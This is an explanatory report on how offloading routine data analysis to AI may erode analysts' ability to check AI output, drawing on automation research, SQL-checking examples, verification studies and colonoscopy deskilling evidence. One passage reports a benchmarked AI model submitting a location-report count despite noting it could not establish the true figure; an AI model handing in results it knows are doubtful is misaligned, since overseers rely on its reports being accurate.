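# Skill atrophy from offloading routine work to AI, and the ability to check what AI produces

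## How routine work keeps checking skills in practice

Data analysts answer questions about an organisation, such as how many customers cancelled last month, by writing queries in SQL, the standard language for retrieving data from databases. An analyst can now type the question in plain English and have an AI system write the query, run it and return the number. The analyst still has to approve the number, and is responsible if a mistake in it leads a manager to cut a budget. But checking a query takes much the same knowledge as writing one, and an analyst who no longer writes queries gets little practice. The worry is skill atrophy, the loss of a skill through disuse.

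Offloading means giving a task, or the thinking in it, to an AI system instead of doing it oneself. Validation means deciding whether an AI output is correct and fit for its purpose before relying on it. A query can count cancellations accurately and still be unfit for its purpose because it treats the wrong date as the day a customer left. Two rates measure how well someone validates. The detection rate is the share of wrong AI outputs that the checker identifies as wrong, and the false alarm rate is the share of correct outputs that the checker flags as wrong. Both are necessary because an analyst who rejects every output has a perfect detection rate but saves no time.

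Anthropic, which develops the Claude AI models, reports in *How Anthropic enables self-service data analytics with Claude* that Claude handles 95% of its business analytics queries, with about 95% accuracy overall. The company credits this more to well-governed data than to better models, as InfoQ (2026) notes. At that accuracy, about one answer in twenty is wrong, and it may look just like the correct ones. *Natural Language Interfaces for Databases* (2025) points out that SQL that runs but is wrong is a common problem, whether a person or an AI writes it. Data teams more widely seem more interested in producing queries than in checking them. In dbt Labs' *2026 State of Analytics Engineering Report* (2026), 72% of teams prioritized AI-assisted coding, while 24% prioritized AI-assisted pipeline management, which includes testing and quality controls. dbt Labs sells data software and surveyed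 363 practitioners and leaders.

### Why the easy tasks matter

Analysts get a lot of practice from routine tasks such as counting yesterday's sign-ups, breaking down revenue by region, or explaining why a dashboard figure moved. These tasks come up all the time, and the analyst often finds out within minutes whether the answer was right. They also look like the safest tasks to hand to AI.

Suppose an analyst wants revenue by region and joins a table of orders to a table of customer addresses. Orders from customers with two addresses on file now appear twice, so the total comes out at $1.3 million when the accounts show $1.1 million. The analyst notices the gap, finds the duplicated rows and fixes the query. This takes ten minutes and isn't meant as training, but someone who has made the mistake half a dozen times looks for it in other people's queries, and in an AI system's. Someone who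 only ever receives the finished number doesn't get this practice in making and correcting the mistake.

Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, explained that people retrieve knowledge from long-term memory efficiently only if they use it often, and that they develop working knowledge of a system only by applying that knowledge and seeing whether it works. Bainbridge considered classroom teaching without practical exercises a poor substitute, because learners have no framework to give the material meaning and soon forget most of it.

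### Bainbridge's argument

Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, wrote about operators in process plants, with some examples from aircraft flight decks. She argued that an engineer who regards the human operator as unreliable automates everything possible and leaves the operator with whatever the engineer could not work out how to automate. The operator then has to watch that the automatic system is working and take over, or call someone who can, when it is not.

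Taking over from the automatic controls takes more skill than running the plant normally, because something has probably gone wrong and the plant needs unusual handling. Yet an operator who has spent months only watching has had no practice. An experienced operator can move a plant to a new output level smoothly and with few adjustments, while an inexperienced one makes it swing back and forth around the target. Bainbridge argued that an experienced operator who has spent long enough monitoring may have become an inexperienced one.

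Watching an automated system is no easier, because even a highly motivated person cannot keep up visual attention for more than about half an hour when very little happens. Operators also do not monitor a system effectively once it has run acceptably for a long time. Making them keep a log does not solve this, because people "can write down numbers without noticing what they are". The system is there because it does the job better than the operator, so the operator cannot follow and check each decision in real time, and can only judge whether the results look acceptable.

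Automation therefore removes the practice that the remaining human role requires. Bainbridge suggested giving operators a short period of hands-on control in every shift, or simulator practice where that was impossible. Bainbridge also argued that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need a human to step in, may require the most spending on operator training.

*Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (Gan and Gan, 2026) reproduces that last point in an economic model. In the simulation, staff look for errors alongside an automated checker, and the organisation decides how much practice to pay for. With a weak checker, the organisation keeps staff in practice. Staff and checker together detect 86.8% of errors, and detection is still 75.0% when the checker first fails. With a strong checker, the organisation stops keeping routine work for practice. Detection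 rises to 99.3% while the checker works, but drops to 21.5% when it first fails. These figures come from chosen parameters, not measurements of a real workplace. The organisation in the model bears the full cost of every missed error and foresees the loss of skill, but lets it happen because that is cheaper on average.

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, think people who supervise AI agents (systems that carry out many steps on their own) closely resemble plant operators. They sum up their position as "oversight degrades the overseer". Analysts do have the advantage of time, since they can usually spend an afternoon on a suspicious figure, and Bainbridge thought people could be impressive problem solvers when they weren't rushed. But a plant failure often sets off an alarm, while an analyst may get no warning that a revenue total is wrong.

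The analyst can also lose track of the current state of the data. Bainbridge described operators arriving 15 to 30 minutes before taking control, to get a feel for what the process was doing. An analyst who has not opened the underlying tables for a month may not know that a column recently changed its meaning. A skilled analyst can fill this gap in information by looking at the tables.

### Three reasons for missing an error

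An analyst who approves a wrong number through lack of skill or care may do so for any of three different reasons, all of which already appear in Bainbridge's paper. Telling them apart matters because a remedy for one may not help with another.

An analyst whose skills have atrophied may once have known to look for duplicated rows but no longer does. The natural remedy is maintenance practice, which means doing some work without AI to keep a skill, even though AI could do it faster. In *Intelligent AI Delegation*, Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026) propose that the software that allocates tasks should occasionally give people work it would otherwise have sent to an AI agent. They accept that this is slightly inefficient, but they worry that people will otherwise remain accountable for outcomes without the hands-on experience to deal with failures.

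Failure to acquire means never building a skill because AI did the work through which a person would have learned it. Bainbridge noted a concern that automated plants were relying on the skills of former manual operators, which later generations could not be expected to have. A junior analyst who has used AI since the first week has no skill to maintain and needs teaching, because an hour of unaided work each Friday may only leave them stuck. Tomašev and colleagues propose assigning juniors tasks at the edge of their ability, with AI help that is reduced as they improve, but they report no trial of this approach.

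Medicine calls these two problems deskilling and never-skilling. *Rethinking AI in clinical decision support* credits Berzin and Topol with introducing both terms, along with mis-skilling, in which a clinician learns the AI's mistakes as if they were knowledge. The paper also notes that expertise is uneven, which is true well outside hospitals. Never-skilling can therefore affect experienced people as well as juniors. A clinician with long general experience can still lack a mental pattern for one particular presentation, and an analyst with ten years of SQL may never have learned the statistical test that an AI system has just run.

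Automation complacency means checking a system less carefully because it is usually right, while still having the skill to check it. The analyst could have found the duplicated rows but did not look, so more SQL practice is unlikely to help. Parasuraman and Manzey's research review, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), found complacency in both novices and experts and concluded that simple practice does not overcome it. It arises when other tasks compete for the person's attention. The review also found that training and instructions do not prevent automation bias, a related problem in which people follow an aid's wrong advice or miss what it fails to flag. The remedy therefore has to change the conditions of checking, for example by giving reviewers fewer things to do at once. Mitchell and colleagues recommend adding deliberate friction to the software and rotating reviewers,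 though none of these measures will help someone who can no longer read a join.

A manager who sees only the missed error cannot tell whether the person was complacent or lacked the skill to catch it. Testing people both with and without the AI tool, as Gan and Gan recommend, gives much better evidence. If an analyst does well alone but misses an error deliberately planted in the AI's output, complacency is the likely cause. If the analyst does badly alone, the skill is missing, and only a record of earlier performance can show whether the analyst ever had it.

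### What Anthropic's engineers reported

Anthropic (2025) surveyed 132 of its own engineers and researchers in August 2025 and interviewed 53 of them for *How AI Is Transforming Work at Anthropic*, published that December. On average, they used Claude in 59% of their work, up from 28% a year earlier, and estimated their productivity gain at 50%, up from 20%. Usage intensity, written *u*, is the share of a worker's tasks done with AI, from 0 to 1, so this group's average *u* was about 0.59. Not all of that use displaced practice, since respondents estimated that 27% of their Claude-assisted work, such as building dashboards, would not have been done otherwise.

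More than half of respondents said they could "fully delegate" at most 20% of their work. Some may have taken "fully delegate" to mean no checking and others light checking, but either way they were still supervising much of what Claude produced.

One engineer compared growing trust in Claude to growing trust in Google Maps. At first the engineer used the app only for unknown routes, which was like "me using Claude to write SQL that I didn't know" while still writing familiar Python by hand. The engineer then began using it for mostly known routes, and now follows it even on the daily commute, trusting that it has accounted for the options. The comparison illustrates all three explanations. The engineer didn't know SQL and had less reason to learn it once Claude could write it. The engineer already knew Python but may no longer be using that skill. And a driver who could check a familiar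 route but doesn't is becoming complacent.

Using Claude well requires supervising it, and supervising it requires the coding skills that heavy use may erode. Anthropic calls this the "paradox of supervision". One engineer worried about that problem more than about losing the ability to work alone. Another said that people who debug by hand learn how the system works by reading documentation and code that turn out to be irrelevant to the fault, and that they miss this when Claude goes straight to it. One engineer agreed that the skills were fading and said "I just don't need them anymore", while some now occasionally solve a problem without Claude to stay sharp.

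Employees reported all of this about themselves, under their own names, to an employer that sells the product. Anthropic's *Claude at Work Survey* questionnaire offered answers to these questions in bands of 20 percentage points, so the averages of 59% and 50% rest on coarse guesses, and "at most 20%" was the lowest option. Anthropic also points to research by METR, an AI research non-profit, in which experienced developers overestimated how much AI sped them up. The survey did not test anyone's skill, so it records a fear of atrophy but can't show whether any occurred.

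The survey is also old for this field. It dates from August 2025, when the best models available to respondents were Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4. By May 2026, Claude was writing more than 80% of the code merged into Anthropic's production codebase, according to an Anthropic Institute figure cited in State of AI's *No, 80% of Anthropic's Engineers Haven't Moved to Agents*. The engineers were probably getting more hands-on practice at the time of the survey than they get now.

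### From offloading to a smaller gain

Bainbridge's argument and the engineers' worry together suggest that offloading routine work to AI lowers people's skill, that less skilled people catch a smaller share of the AI's errors, and that the missed errors shrink the productivity gain that made offloading attractive. Any one of these three claims could be false even if the other two are true.

Offloading routine work to AI would not weaken people's skills if the remaining work, including checking, gave them enough practice. Gan and Gan cite evidence from colonoscopy and aviation that people who routinely use automation perform worse without it, but they caution that this evidence does not isolate the mechanism. Weaker SQL skills would not impair checking if people could still recognise a bad query after losing the ability to write a good one, or if the useful checks needed little SQL. For instance,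 comparing a revenue total with the accounts mostly requires knowing that the accounts exist.

If AI writes 1,000 queries at 95% accuracy, 50 are wrong. An analyst who catches 80% of errors lets 10 through, and one who catches 40% lets through 30. Whether those 20 extra errors cancel the time saved on the other queries depends on how much harm each one does, which could be a moment's confusion in a meeting or a mispriced product line. The damage may not grow smoothly as checking skill declines. *Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) models a rational worker and shows that arbitrarily small differences in the ability to verify can lead to sharply different behaviour. In the model, strong checkers gain from AI, while some others rationally delegate too much and check less, and the institution gets worse work from them even when AI raises the basic success rate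 on the task.

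## Checking an AI-written query and an AI-run data investigation

A database stores data in tables. In a table of orders, each row is one order and each column holds one fact about it, such as its date or value. An SQL query specifies which tables to read, which rows to keep and what to calculate. Companies usually keep different facts about an order in different tables, so many queries need a join. A join matches rows in one table to rows in another through a value they share, such as an order number. An order that matches two rows in the other table appears twice in the result. An inner join drops any order that has no match, while a left join keeps it and leaves the other table's columns blank.

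Suppose a shop has three orders. Order A is worth 100, order B 50 and order C 80, so the true total is 230. A went out in two shipments, B went out in one, and C has not shipped yet. A manager who has been asking an AI system about deliveries now asks it for the total value of orders, and the AI joins orders to shipments:

```sql
SELECT SUM(orders.value)
FROM orders
JOIN shipments ON shipments.order_id = orders.order_id;
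```

In SQL, a plain JOIN is an inner join, so the query adds up these three rows:

| Order | Value | Shipment |
|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 1 |
| A | 100 | 2 |
| B | 50 | 3 |

The result is 250. The query counts A twice, which adds 100, and omits C, which removes 80. The errors partly cancel, so the total is only about 9% too high. The query runs without an error message, and a manager who expected a little over 200 would have no reason to question the total.

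### Six checks on a query

The checker first restates the question so that it has only one meaning, here "the total value of all orders, whether or not they have shipped". This already gives the checker reason to doubt a query that mentions shipments. Most requests are less exact. McDonald, a database specialist, points out that "top customers" might mean those with the highest revenue, the most orders or the biggest growth, and that "last quarter" might mean the calendar quarter or the company's financial quarter. An AI system that guesses wrong will probably still return a plausible answer. Gu, Shang and colleagues (2023), in *How Do Analysts Understand and Verify AI-Assisted Data Analyses?*, give the example of someone who asks how many items bought in November were returned. The AI answers five, the number of units, but the person wanted the number of different products, which was two.

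The reviewer then checks the definitions, such as whether an order's value includes tax and whether a cancelled order still counts. Observable, which makes data-analysis tools, warns that teams mean different things by "active users", "revenue" and "churn", and that AI silently uses whichever definition is most available in the data. Some definitions are very hard to find. McDonald describes companies where, if the fiscal year starts on a weekend, staff ignore the obvious table and calculate the figure from two others.

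The checker then reads the joins and filters. For each join, they ask how many rows in one table can match a single row in the other, and what happens to a row with no match. An order can have several shipments or none, so both checks reveal a fault in this example. A filter keeps only the rows that meet a condition, such as orders placed in November. The checker has to compare the filters with the restated question, because a missing filter can't be seen in the query itself. *Insights into Natural Language Database Query Errors* (2024) examined four older AI systems. In the best of them, which used GPT-4, 42% of wrong queries had a fault in the filtering clause and 20% had one in a join. About a fifth of that system's wrong queries needed only a one-word change.

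Counting rows before and after each join tests what the join did. In this example a row count misses the problem, because the extra copy of A makes up for the missing C and the total stays at three. The checker also has to count distinct orders. Adding `COUNT(*)` and `COUNT(DISTINCT orders.order_id)` to the query returns both numbers. Distinct orders fall from three to two, which means one is missing, and three rows for two orders means one appears twice.

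Reconciling means comparing the result with a total from an independent source, such as the finance department's ledger. Another query with the same join is not independent, even if a different AI system wrote it. The ledger shows 230, so 250 is wrong unless the two figures cover different orders. But the gap of 20 doesn't match the value of any order, so it doesn't help identify the cause. A team that tolerates differences of up to 10% would also accept it.

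Finally, the checker should recompute a few cases by hand, choosing them from the original orders table rather than the query's output. Someone who picks rows from the output may notice that A appears twice but can't pick C, because C is missing from it.

The same checks guard against a bad repair. An AI system may respond to the missing C by switching to a left join, which restores C but still counts A twice, so the total rises to 330. This corrects one fault but moves the total further from the correct figure, and someone who judges only by the total may undo it. The question is only about orders, so the correct query leaves out shipments.

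### Which checks need SQL

Someone who no longer writes SQL can still do much of this, but not all of it.

| Check | Skill it needs | Could someone who no longer writes SQL do it? |
|---|---|---|
| Restate the question | Knowing what decision the number will inform | Yes |
| Confirm the definitions | Knowing how the business defines its terms, and the exceptions | Mostly. Seeing which definition the query used takes some reading of SQL |
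| Read the joins and filters | Reading SQL and knowing how the tables relate | Only if they can still read it |
| Count rows around each join | Writing a short query and knowing what the counts should be | With a template or AI help, if they remember to count distinct orders |
| Reconcile with an independent total | Knowing which outside figure to trust and what it covers | Yes |
| Recompute a sample by hand | Arithmetic, and finding the original records | Yes, if someone can make the query list its rows as well as the total |

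These answers are judgements, since nobody seems to have tested the six checks on people who used to write SQL and stopped. The closest evidence comes from Gu and colleagues, who watched 22 professional analysts check AI analyses written in Python. Some analysts who knew SQL but not Python could follow the code by translating it into operations they recognised. One worked out the steps in SQL and compared them with the AI's explanation. Other analysts couldn't fully follow the code and were less confident in their checking. This suggests a checker needs to understand operations such as filtering, merging and grouping more than the grammar of a particular language. An analyst who has forgotten how to write a join, but remembers that joins can duplicate rows, may still be a useful checker.

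McDonald takes the stricter view that only people who know SQL can see whether a query matches their intent. This is too strong when a reliable outside total exists, because anyone can compare 250 with the ledger. McDonald's view is more convincing for a new question, such as how many people who bought a gift card in March returned in April, because there may be no outside figure to compare and the checker then has to judge the query itself.

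*A vision of AI for data work*, an essay by the data scientist varunprajan, argues that a 300-line custom query is much harder to check than a result from a semantic layer, which is a shared set of metric definitions that software turns into queries. The essay describes a product manager who wanted to break down an experiment's results in a way that the company's experimentation platform did not support. Claude wrote a query of several hundred lines and tested each subgroup for statistical significance without correcting for the number of tests. The result looked plausible, but on a quick skim the data scientist thought it was wrong. The essay also notes that data scientists have no equivalent of software engineers' code review to stop bad analyses.

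### Checking an investigation

In a data investigation, an AI system runs a series of queries to explain something, such as why a figure changed. The explanation can be wrong even if every query passes all six checks.

Suppose a shop's conversion rate, the share of visits that end in a purchase, falls from 10% to 9% in a week. The AI finds that a new checkout page went live between the two weeks and blames the page. The fall is real and so is the launch date. But desktop visitors converted at 12% and mobile visitors at 6% in both weeks. Only the desktop share of traffic changed, from two thirds to one half. With 600 visits a week, the figures are:

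| | Week 1 visits | Week 1 purchases | Week 2 visits | Week 2 purchases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Desktop | 400 | 48 (12%) | 300 | 36 (12%) |
| Mobile | 200 | 12 (6%) | 300 | 18 (6%) |
| Total | 600 | 60 (10%) | 600 | 54 (9%) |

The overall rate is the average of the two devices' rates, weighted by their share of visits. If *s* is the desktop share, the rate is 12*s* + 6(1 − *s*) percent, which is 10% when *s* is two thirds and 9% when *s* is one half. The change in traffic accounts for the whole fall, so none of it is due to the checkout page.

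The checker tests the AI's explanation by asking what else would be true if it were right. A worse checkout page should lower conversion on at least one device, but neither device's rate changed. The page could still have put off some desktop customers while something else attracted others, but the AI would need evidence for that.

The checker should then ask why the traffic changed, because the percentages alone don't show whether purchases rose or fell. If desktop visits stayed at 400 while an advertising campaign doubled mobile visits from 200 to 400, purchases rose from 60 to 72. If mobile visits stayed at 200 and desktop visits halved from 400 to 200, purchases fell from 60 to 36. Conversion drops from 10% to 9% in both cases. A manager who responds by removing the new page would waste effort in the first case and overlook a serious loss of customers in the second.

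This requires knowing that an average can change even when the average within each group doesn't. It also requires thinking to split the figures by device, out of dozens of possible splits such as by country or by new and returning customers. It doesn't require writing SQL if a dashboard already shows visits and purchases by device. Analysts learn which splits to try by explaining many small changes in dashboard figures.

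The wording of the request matters too. Observable recommends asking questions whose answer could be no, such as "Did our recent campaign have an impact?" A request to show the campaign's impact assumes there was one, and Observable warns that AI will then find an impact whether or not it is real. A manager who asks how the new checkout page reduced conversion wrongly assumes that it did.

### How often AI gets it right

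AI systems now answer most individual database questions correctly. Benchmarks test this by running the SQL that a system writes for a question in English and comparing the result with a reference answer. *Argo-Bench* (Tomitsuka, Raayatsanati and colleagues, 2026) reports that by September 24, 2026, the best score on Spider 2.0-Snow, a benchmark with large databases, had reached 96.7%, up from 23.8% when the benchmark was released. On BIRD, another widely used benchmark, the top system scored 82.4% and humans scored 93.0%.

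These scores are less exact than they look because many of the reference answers are wrong. In *Pervasive Annotation Errors Break Text-to-SQL Benchmarks and Leaderboards*, Jin and Zhu (2026) report that SQL experts auditing the benchmarks with an AI reviewer found errors in 52.8% of the examples in a BIRD subset and in 62.8% of the 121 Spider 2.0-Snow examples with public answers. The count includes ambiguous questions as well as faulty queries. One reference query used a column that includes kindergarten to answer a question about grades 1 to 12, and another swapped latitude and longitude. When the auditors corrected a sample of 100 BIRD examples, one system's score on them rose from 62% to 81%, moving it from seventh to first among 16 systems. Spider's developers have updated their reference queries since the audit.

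The audit also shows that human checkers approved many faulty examples in BIRD, even though the benchmark used double-blind annotation followed by expert review.

AI systems may also have memorised the answers. In *LuthorSQL*, Memon, Jhaveri and colleagues (2026) found that Claude Opus 5.5 could reproduce between 48% and 92% of the reference queries in three public benchmarks word for word without seeing how the databases were organised. But memorisation doesn't explain its performance, because its accuracy held up when the researchers renamed everything in the databases, and it answered 95.6% to 97.4% of questions correctly on databases published after its training data ended. It answered only 77.3% of 796 BIRD questions correctly. BIRD's faulty reference answers probably explain part of that gap, though the newer questions may also have been easier. The error rate of 3% to 4% on new databases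 is a little lower than the roughly 5% Anthropic reports for its own business analytics.

Accuracy is much lower when a task takes many steps. Tomitsuka and colleagues at the data-analysis company TextQL simulated a New York food delivery business with 235 tables and 7.5 billion rows. They set 210 tasks, such as forecasting costs, banning fraudulent accounts and rebuilding finance dashboards. They knew the true answers because they had created the business. The best of the 14 models, Claude Opus 5.5, solved 34.8% of the tasks and averaged 59.5 out of 100. The simulated data is tidier than most companies' data, with no outdated tables that contradict current ones, but the tasks may be harder than an analyst's usual work. The researchers say the benchmark compares AI systems and doesn't estimate how well they would do at a real company.

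Many of the failing runs used sound methods. In one task, the AI had to judge whether each discount offer had paid off, for members and for non-members, which meant working out who was a member when each offer went out. Members whose card is declined keep their benefits for seven days and then lose them, although their contract stays on file for weeks. Twenty-four failing runs relied on the contract dates, and seven of those got every other figure right to within a few dollars. GPT-6.1 Sol also began with the contract dates, but it then compared its list of members with the orders that had received a member benefit, as a human checker would. It found 1,057 orders from supposed members that had no benefit, started again and passed.

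Another task asked where to cut $9.6 million from courier bonuses. GPT-6 Astra carefully calculated where the bonuses bought the fewest hours of work and cut there. But the company pays bonuses to avoid higher surge pay at busy times, so the plan lost $86,281. Cutting every bonus by the same proportion would have saved about $400,000. Claude Opus 5.5's plan took the purpose of the bonuses into account and saved $3.09 million. When the researchers stated that purpose in the prompt and added that the company had randomly withheld some bonuses, the average score across models and settings rose from 18.5 to 61.7. A checker who can't read the code could still catch this kind of mistake by asking what the bonuses are for.

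In a third task, 46 of 47 completed runs undercounted location reports from couriers' phones. The app sent a report every half hour when a courier was idle, but the database stored only one an hour. GPT-6 Astra wrote that its count did not establish how many reports the app had sent, but submitted the count anyway. A reviewer who read that note would have had good reason to question the count before accepting it.

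### What people check and what they miss

In 41 of the 52 attempts to verify an AI's analysis that Gu and colleagues recorded, analysts began by reading what the AI had done rather than checking whether the data made sense. After noticing a possible problem, they often turned to the data. One saw that the number of rows in a merged table didn't match a quick mental estimate, and another became suspicious because 2,800 flights in a day seemed too many. But following the AI's steps could also mislead analysts. One formed a wrong expectation of the result from the AI's explanation and code, then approved the answer because it matched.

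*How Do People Debug Complex SQL Queries With LLMs?* (Sullivan, Cao and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar preference for reading. Sixteen people, half of them beginners, repaired complex faulty queries, usually with ChatGPT available. Thirteen traced a repaired query clause by clause and 13 ran one to look at the output, but only five inspected intermediate results and only three compared individual rows with the requirements. In three cases, people finished a task without verifying the repair. The median time was 1.3 minutes for verification and 5.5 minutes for understanding the problem. Row counts and hand-worked samples would expose the duplicated order A, but they seem to be among the checks that people do least.

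With ChatGPT available, participants completed 32 of 43 tasks, and 23 of the 32 repairs were correct. They answered only 14 of 24 comprehension questions correctly. GPT-5.4, the model that most participants used, repaired the same faulty queries with 90% to 100% accuracy when the researchers gave them to it directly. The two repair results are not directly comparable, because many participants used the AI differently. More than half of the prompts that contained SQL left out both the task requirements and the database structure, and some participants asked only for hints because they wanted to solve the problem themselves.

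*Natural Language Interfaces for Databases* compares writing SQL with checking it more directly. Twenty people who knew SQL each answered 12 questions. Ten wrote the queries by hand, and ten used a commercial tool based on GPT-4o, an older model. The AI group took 31% less time per question but got 46% right, compared with 64% for the group writing by hand. With so few people, the difference in accuracy could be due to chance (p = 0.08), and it shrinks to 14 points without one session in which the tool kept timing out. Both groups produced about the same number of correct answers per hour, 4.6 with AI and 4.2 without.

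Of the 65 wrong answers in the AI group, 34 came from queries that ran normally and returned a believable result. So did 26 of the 43 wrong answers from people who wrote their own SQL. When asked how many authors were named Adam, four of the ten AI users submitted a query that searched for those letters anywhere in the name. The query also counted people with the surname Adams, such as Douglas Adams, and returned 39 instead of 21. Looking at a few of the matching names would have revealed the mistake.

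People's satisfaction with an answer was a poor guide to whether it was right. Among the four people in the AI group with usable recordings, 10 of 23 answers were wrong on tasks where they said something positive. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) found a similar problem in three studies of people checking a record of an AI agent's steps. People missed small errors with large effects. A redesigned display listing the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions helped them find errors faster and made them more confident, but did not meaningfully improve their accuracy.

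People without technical training have particular trouble noticing what an AI has left out. *Non-programmers Assessing AI-Generated Code* (Virk and Liu, 2025) showed ten marketing and sales professionals plain-language accounts of eight AI analyses. The researchers warned them that the AI often made mistakes and offered a bonus to those who did best. Participants did not consistently catch any of the flaws, and they were more likely to spot faulty logic than a missing step. When the AI explained sudden sales peaks without considering holidays, most participants missed the omission, although seasonal demand is basic marketing knowledge. The AI's investigation of the checkout page has a similar omission, because it never mentions the split by device.

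Better presentation helped people notice one simple flaw. The AI had been asked to find the best price between $800 and $1,200 but had tested only $1,000. Five of ten people noticed this when they read ordinary paragraphs, and eight of nine did when the researchers laid out the method in separate steps. When the researchers also listed alternative methods, only four of nine noticed, perhaps because the extra technical detail was distracting. The groups are too small to show how much each format helps. More elaborate tools have not reliably helped. *Insights into Natural Language Database Query Errors* describes a study in which 26 people repaired AI-written SQL, either directly or with step-by-step explanations, diagrams or a chatbot. According to *Natural Language Interfaces for Databases*, the added tools did not significantly improve overall speed or accuracy.

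The largest improvement came from pointing out the error. Law, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linking Event-sequence Data Claims to Analytic Provenance in Chatbots*, asked 90 people whose work involved data analysis to rate ten claims about an online shop, four of which contained planted errors such as a missing filter. On a scale from −3 (very inaccurate) to +3 (very accurate), people who saw no explanation gave the wrong claims an average of +1.63. Those who saw the code were undecided on average, at +0.03. Those who saw the steps of the analysis, with the inconsistency marked in red, gave them −2.17. This group also rated the correct claims higher than the group with no explanation did, so the display did not just make people suspicious of everything. But the software had already found the errors, and people only had to believe it. The experiment did not include an error that the software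 had failed to mark.

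## Judging whether experienced workers have lost skill

A missed error doesn't by itself show that an analyst has lost skill. To show that AI use caused skill atrophy, a researcher has to measure how well the same people do the work without AI before and after they spend some months using it. The researcher also needs a comparison group of similar people who kept working without AI.

Testing people without AI matters because their output with it can improve while their own skill declines. The earlier test shows that they had the skill to begin with. The comparison group accounts for other changes, such as a harder second test or a busier season.

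Suppose an employer tests two groups of analysts on queries that contain planted errors. Both groups start with a detection rate of 80%. A year later, the group that received AI catches 68% of the errors and the group that didn't catches 76%. The estimated effect of AI is the first group's change minus the second group's change:

(68 − 80) − (76 − 80) = −8 percentage points

The first group fell by 12 points, but AI probably didn't cause four of those, because the second group also fell by four. This assumes that the two groups would have changed by the same amount without AI, which is most plausible if the employer chooses at random who gets it.

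Even a clean result could reflect effort rather than skill. People who expect to have AI back the next day may not look very hard. The researcher could test for this by adding a round and paying people for accuracy in it. If their performance recovers at once, they probably still had the skill.

### Colonoscopy and the problem of attention

In a colonoscopy, a doctor called an endoscopist examines the large bowel with a camera on a flexible tube. The endoscopist looks for and removes adenomas, which are growths that can develop into cancer. AI systems can analyse the video live and mark possible growths on the screen.

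Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied 19 endoscopists at four Polish centres that introduced an AI system for colonoscopy in late 2021. Each endoscopist had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. The AI switched on automatically on some days and off on others, so they still did some procedures without it. In the three months or so before the AI arrived, they found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of procedures (226 of 795). In the three months or so afterwards, the rate in procedures without AI was 22.4% (145 of 648). The 95% confidence interval for the change runs from −10.5 to −1.6 percentage points, so chance alone is an unlikely explanation, but the true fall could be anything from slight to very large.

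The researchers therefore had results for the same endoscopists working without AI, before and after it was introduced. They had no comparison group, because every endoscopist in the study worked at a centre that had introduced the AI. This is a serious gap, because the percentage depends on the patients as well as the doctors. It falls if the endoscopists overlook more adenomas, but it also falls if fewer of their patients have any, and nobody knows how many adenomas they missed.

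The patients in the second period were younger, with a median age of 59 rather than 62, and endoscopists found adenomas in 35.6% of patients aged 60 or over but only 14.8% of younger ones. A larger share of the later patients were men, who have adenomas more often, which should have raised the detection rate. When Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for sex and for whether patients had reached 60, the odds of finding an adenoma were still lower after the AI arrived (odds ratio 0.69, where 1 would mean no change). But this adjustment does not distinguish between a patient of 61 and a patient of 80, and the researchers did not know why more than a third of the patients had come for a colonoscopy.

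The workload also changed. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on January 1, 2022, which let the centres take more patients from their waiting lists. The number of diagnostic procedures, with and without AI, rose from 795 to 1,382 over a similar length of time. Busier doctors may look less carefully, but the researchers had no data on how long the doctors spent examining the bowel, which would have helped to show whether they were rushing.

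Even with the AI switched on, endoscopists found an adenoma in 25.3% of procedures in the second period, compared with 28.4% before the AI arrived, although chance could explain this difference. A change in patients or workload could lower the percentage on days with and without the AI, as could a loss of skill that the AI only partly made up for.

The fall was also very uneven. Among the 14 male endoscopists, the percentage fell by 2.9 points, which could be chance. Among the five women, it fell by 15.1 points, from a much higher starting level of 37.5%. The percentage also fell most at the centres where it started highest. Budzyń and colleagues acknowledge that the centres' results may show regression to the mean, in which more ordinary months tend to follow unusually good ones.

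Even if the endoscopists did get worse, they may not have lost skill. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that people who rely on AI become "less motivated, less focused, and less responsible" when they work without it, which is closer to automation complacency than to atrophy. The researchers also cite an experiment on breast scans in which doctors detected less when they expected AI support, which suggests that they made less effort.

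The endoscopists also kept practising without AI. They averaged about 42 diagnostic procedures each in the first period and 34 in the second, and the second figure leaves out the first 100 procedures at each centre. Their total practice may have fallen further, because these counts exclude screening. Still, three months of part-time AI use seems a short time for doctors with an average of nearly 28 years' experience to lose their ability to recognise adenomas. An analyst who does badly without AI may also be making less effort, so a poor score on an unassisted test doesn't prove that they have lost the skill.

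Margondai, Rader and colleagues (2026), in *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier*, call the Polish result a contested first signal. One objection they report is that other outcomes did not decline significantly, which would be surprising if skill had really been lost. This objection is weaker than it sounds, because the average number of adenomas per procedure fell from 0.54 to 0.43. That fall of about a fifth matches the proportional fall in the main measure and narrowly missed statistical significance. The number of advanced adenomas stayed almost the same, but these are too rare for the study to rule out a sizeable change.

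In a letter to the journal that published the study, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) offer a more favourable reading, which they call skill reallocation. When a tool reliably spots growths, endoscopists may practise spotting them less and put more effort into other parts of the job, such as making sure they see the whole bowel lining. This could be true, but Budzyń and colleagues did not measure whether those other parts improved. In their reply to the letters, they describe their study as "hypothesis-generating" and say the field needs high-quality clinical studies to determine whether the effect is real.

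### Later colonoscopy studies

In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori (who also worked on the Polish study) and colleagues (2026) followed 13 Norwegian endoscopists before, during and after a period of using AI. They counted the procedures in which an endoscopist found a growth of at least 5 millimetres, a measure that needs no laboratory test. The six experienced endoscopists found one in 28.3% of procedures before AI and 27.2% after its removal, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Three of the six improved and three got worse. The seven less experienced endoscopists improved while they had AI, but showed no significant gain or loss after its removal.

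This is evidence against a large and lasting loss, but it conflicts with the Polish result less than it seems. For the experienced group, the 95% confidence interval for the odds ratio runs from 0.76 to 1.12. At the low end, the percentage would have fallen from 28% to about 23%, a drop nearly as large as the one in Poland. AI did not improve this group's results while it was on, so its members may not have relied on it much. Like the Polish study, this one had no comparison group of endoscopists who never used AI.

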